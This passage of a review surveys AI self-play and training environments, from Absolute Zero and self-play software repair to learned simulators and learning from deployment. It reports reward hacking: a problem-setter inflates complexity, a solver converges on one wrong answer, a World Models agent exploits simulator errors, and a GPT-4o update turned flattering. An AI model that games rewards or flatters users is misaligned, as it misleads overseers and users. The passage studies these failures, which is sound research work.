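The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The reward for setting a problem is the share of attempts at it that fail, or zero if they all fail. A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves in seven earns 0.125. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

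They trained coding models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and tested them on problems that people had written. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Model size | Coding before | Coding after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| 14 billion weights | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

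The models improved much more in mathematics than in coding, although this training used only programs. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4 across both subjects, compared with 48.6 for the best competing model, which was trained on 57,000 problems from people.

Zhao and colleagues also report that rival models trained on code gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. This average exaggerates Absolute Zero's advantage, because four of the six rivals started from a model that already scored 37. The two that started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero gained about four points, still far less than Absolute Zero's 15. But "zero data" describes only this stage of training. The Qwen models had already learned from trillions of tokens of text and code, so self-play may mostly have taught them to use mathematics they already knew.

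### Why the supply of problems dries up

The 3-billion-parameter model appeared to stop improving on its own kinds of problem after about 200 training steps. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) investigated such failures in a similar system that had to predict the output of programs. A filter rejected any program that crashed or gave different outputs on two runs. Accuracy rose from 14 percent to as much as 71 percent with the filter, but fell below 1 percent without it, under every reward tested.

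The collapse happened in two ways. When the reward depended on agreement among the solver's own 16 attempts, the solver learned to repeat the same wrong answer. When the reward depended on the true output, the pool of problems filled with programs that had no stable output, so the solver had nothing reliable to learn. In an experiment with the agreement reward, the solver scored 65 percent when the filter let through a fifth of the invalid programs, but only 0.4 percent when the filter let through two-fifths.

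Even the filtered system stopped improving at about step 440. It learned quickly from new problems for about the first 160 steps, then more slowly by replaying old ones. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposed problems entered the pool, mainly because the others were too easy or too hard for the solver.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found a related problem in a system that proves theorems in Lean. The problem-writing part of the system learned to earn rewards by making problems needlessly complicated. In a long training run, more than 80 percent of its theorems eventually had conclusions that joined claims with "or". The researchers added a Guide, a copy of the starting model that scores each problem for clarity and for relevance to a particular unsolved problem. With the Guide, the theorems stayed simple, and the researchers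 predict from fitted curves that the system would eventually solve 7 percent more problems than ordinary RL.

After 200 rounds, the researchers' 7-billion-weight model had solved more of the 3,323 target problems than a 671-billion-weight model did with four attempts at each. But the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes, so this doesn't show that it would do better than the larger one on new theorems. People supplied the target problems, and the researchers read the problems the Guide let through to refine its instructions.

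*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes earlier research in which self-improving models got better at answering on the first attempt, but their answers became less varied and they got worse at unfamiliar problems. A developer who tracked only scores on the system's own kind of problem would have missed these declines, which is a good reason to include independent held-out families of problems.

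### Bringing in problems from outside

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a thought experiment to explain one limit of Absolute Zero, which uses the programming language Python. A person who could interact only with Python might learn everything about how the language behaves. But they could never learn how real software projects work, because those projects depend on many decisions that do not follow from the language's rules.

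Their own agent therefore plants bugs in real software and then tries to repair them. This raised its scores by 10.4 and 7.8 points on two software repair benchmarks, and throughout training it did better than the same model trained on bug reports and tests from people. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the agent made superficial one-line changes and learned little from them. It learned more when they told it to remove whole sections of code or undo past improvements. They also used failed repairs as new problems.

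Several 2026 systems use even more outside input. In *SWE-growth* (2026), the program that plants bugs draws on tasks the agent failed in the previous round, and a fixed teacher model attempts the same repairs. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes agents that explore unfamiliar software and turn the functions they discover into tasks. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds environments from reusable parts, so one repair can fix a fault in many environments. One round of repairs raised the share of solvable environments from 71.6 to 88.3 percent.

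These systems have a better source of variety than a closed loop does, but most of that variety comes from software that people wrote. *EnvHarness* (2026) also points out that automatic generators tend to work in only one domain, so a developer who wants agents to learn both accounting and laboratory work may need a separate generator for each.

### How rich self-play would have to be

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen considers the self-play of evolution and of children much richer in ideas than AlphaZero's. He therefore rejects some people's argument that general AI must be close because current algorithms can learn anything from enough data and self-play provides unlimited data.

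Children playing shop decide who is the shopkeeper, invent prices, argue about whether a leaf counts as money, and change the game when it gets boring. Each child has to work out what the others want and what the rules should be. AlphaZero never has to do either. Absolute Zero writes new programs, but always for the same three kinds of exercise, scored the same way.

The results from Pu and colleagues support Benson-Tilsen's objection, since a system that can generate unlimited problems may run out of useful ones within a few hundred steps. But he doesn't identify which missing ideas matter most, so developers get little guidance about what to add. His objection is also to current versions of self-play. A population of agents that trade, teach and invent rules for one another might overcome it, and Clune's proposal allows for such populations.

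### Learned simulators such as Genie 3

Programmers have to write every rule of an ordinary simulated world. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, instead learned to predict the next image of a world from earlier images and a user's actions. A developer can describe a warehouse or a mountain path in words, and the model generates it at 24 images per second while a person or agent moves through it. Further instructions can change the weather or add an object. Google DeepMind had its SIMA agent pursue simple goals in these worlds.

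Huang and colleagues regard this as a promising foundation for training agents, but Google DeepMind listed serious limits for Genie 3. Its worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and its visual memory reached back about one minute. Agents could take only a limited range of actions, and the model had trouble simulating several independent agents together. It therefore could not simulate a month at work or a complicated negotiation.

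Small errors also accumulate. A three-minute session at 24 images per second contains 4,320 images. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake, only about 1 percent of sessions would have none. Many mistakes would be harmless, such as a leaf that changes shape, but an agent that sees boxes vanish whenever it looks away will wrongly learn that boxes don't stay where they were left.

Agents can also exploit the errors in a learned simulation. In the 2018 paper "World Models", David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned version of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. In one setting, the agent found a way to move that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It scored about 2,100 in the simulation but under 200 in the real game, no better than an agent that moved at random. Making the simulation less predictable prevented this and raised the real score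 to about 1,100.

Learned simulators have since become good enough for much harder games. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on recordings of people playing *Minecraft*, then had it practise only inside a learned simulator. It found diamonds in the real game, which takes thousands of actions, but in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. Developers still have to decide what counts as success in a generated world, and a simulator trained on video can simulate little that videos don't show.

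### Learning from the world itself

Learning from the real world avoids simulation errors. In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argue that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They think AI is close to having learned all it can from human data in fields such as mathematics and coding, whereas the data from an agent's experience improves as the agent does. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

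Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from streams of experience that last months or years, with rewards based on measured results. A health assistant could track someone's sleep and exercise through a wearable device and adjust its advice according to how their heart rate changes. Today, people often rate a model's answer before anyone has tried the advice. Like Demski, Silver and Sutton think such ratings limit a system to what its raters can recognise as good.

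Deployment could supply the long and varied tasks that the other processes lack, including problems that no laboratory would think to invent. But the feedback is often slow and noisy. Suppose that over a month, one health plan lowers resting heart rate by one beat per minute more than another, while individual changes typically vary by about five beats. An AI assistant would need data from about 400 people on each plan to detect the difference reliably.

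Quick feedback is easier to use but can reward the wrong thing. The code editor Cursor trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept its suggestions, and reported in 2025 that a new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. This works well because a programmer can usually judge a short suggestion on sight. When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o that year, the update made the model too flattering. OpenAI withdrew it within days and said the ratings had probably contributed.

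Learning from users also puts their privacy at risk, because the most useful records include their messages, health data and mistakes at work. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, which had memorised them from its training text. A company could keep what a system learns from one customer in a separate copy, but then other customers would not benefit from it.

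Learning by trial and error is dangerous when errors can hurt people. An agent can safely lose a million games of chess, but it cannot try a million treatments on patients. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts on its own for long periods. They also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing concern and change its behaviour, and the time that physical experiments take may slow AI progress.

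### Why collections fill with checkable problems

Huang and colleagues describe an asymmetry between making problems and checking answers. In mathematics and programming, good new problems are hard to produce, but a computer can check the answers easily. In healthcare or creative writing, anyone can think of a difficult problem, but judging an answer takes expertise or depends on taste.

A sorting program can be judged much faster than an attempt to found a research field. A computer can test the program on thousands of random lists in seconds, checking that each result is in order and contains the same numbers as before, so an agent can make 16 attempts and learn from them almost immediately. Claude Shannon founded information theory with a paper in 1948, but the paper's importance depended on what many other people did with it over the following decades. If it took ten years to judge such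 a paper, an agent that wrote 16 of them at once would have to wait ten years to learn from any of them.

Developers therefore have several reasons to collect sorting problems, which cost less, give a cleaner reward, and produce scores that companies can publish. Quality filters strengthen the bias toward these problems. Absolute Zero accepts only programs that give the same output every time, which excludes even a simple dice game, and the filter that Pu and colleagues found essential also excludes programs whose output varies. So developers who insist on trustworthy feedback may lose some coverage.

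Benson-Tilsen argues that current systems are optimised for short, easy-to-score tasks with many examples, and that people overestimate the systems' understanding as a result. But training on checkable problems may still help with other tasks. Founding a field involves proofs, calculations and experiments, many of which a computer or another researcher can check. It also involves choosing a question that nobody has thought worth asking, and there is no comparable way to check that choice.

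One way to reward work that is hard to check is to have a language model grade it against a checklist, as in Corecraft. "Rubrics as Rewards" (Gunjal et al., 2025) reported that checklists improved results on a medical benchmark by roughly 30 percent in relative terms, compared with asking a model for one overall score. That benchmark also uses checklists for grading, so it doesn't independently test whether the advice helped patients.

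Model judges also have weaknesses that training can exploit. Huang and colleagues note that these judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions, and answers they wrote themselves. Some researchers add rules against flattery or have the judge compare two pieces of writing instead of scoring them separately. Others use exact checks where they can, for example to confirm that an email went to the right address, and have a model judge only the wording. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that a judge's rewards can be no better than its competence. For example, a judge that would have dismissed Shannon's paper would train an agent not to write one like it.

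Historical records could provide feedback on the choice of questions without decades of waiting. Developers could train a system only on research published before 1948, ask it which new questions deserve attention, and compare its choices with the fields that later flourished. But this would penalise the system for choosing a good question that nobody happened to pursue, and rewarding it this way might teach it to predict what researchers will find attractive instead of what they ought to study.
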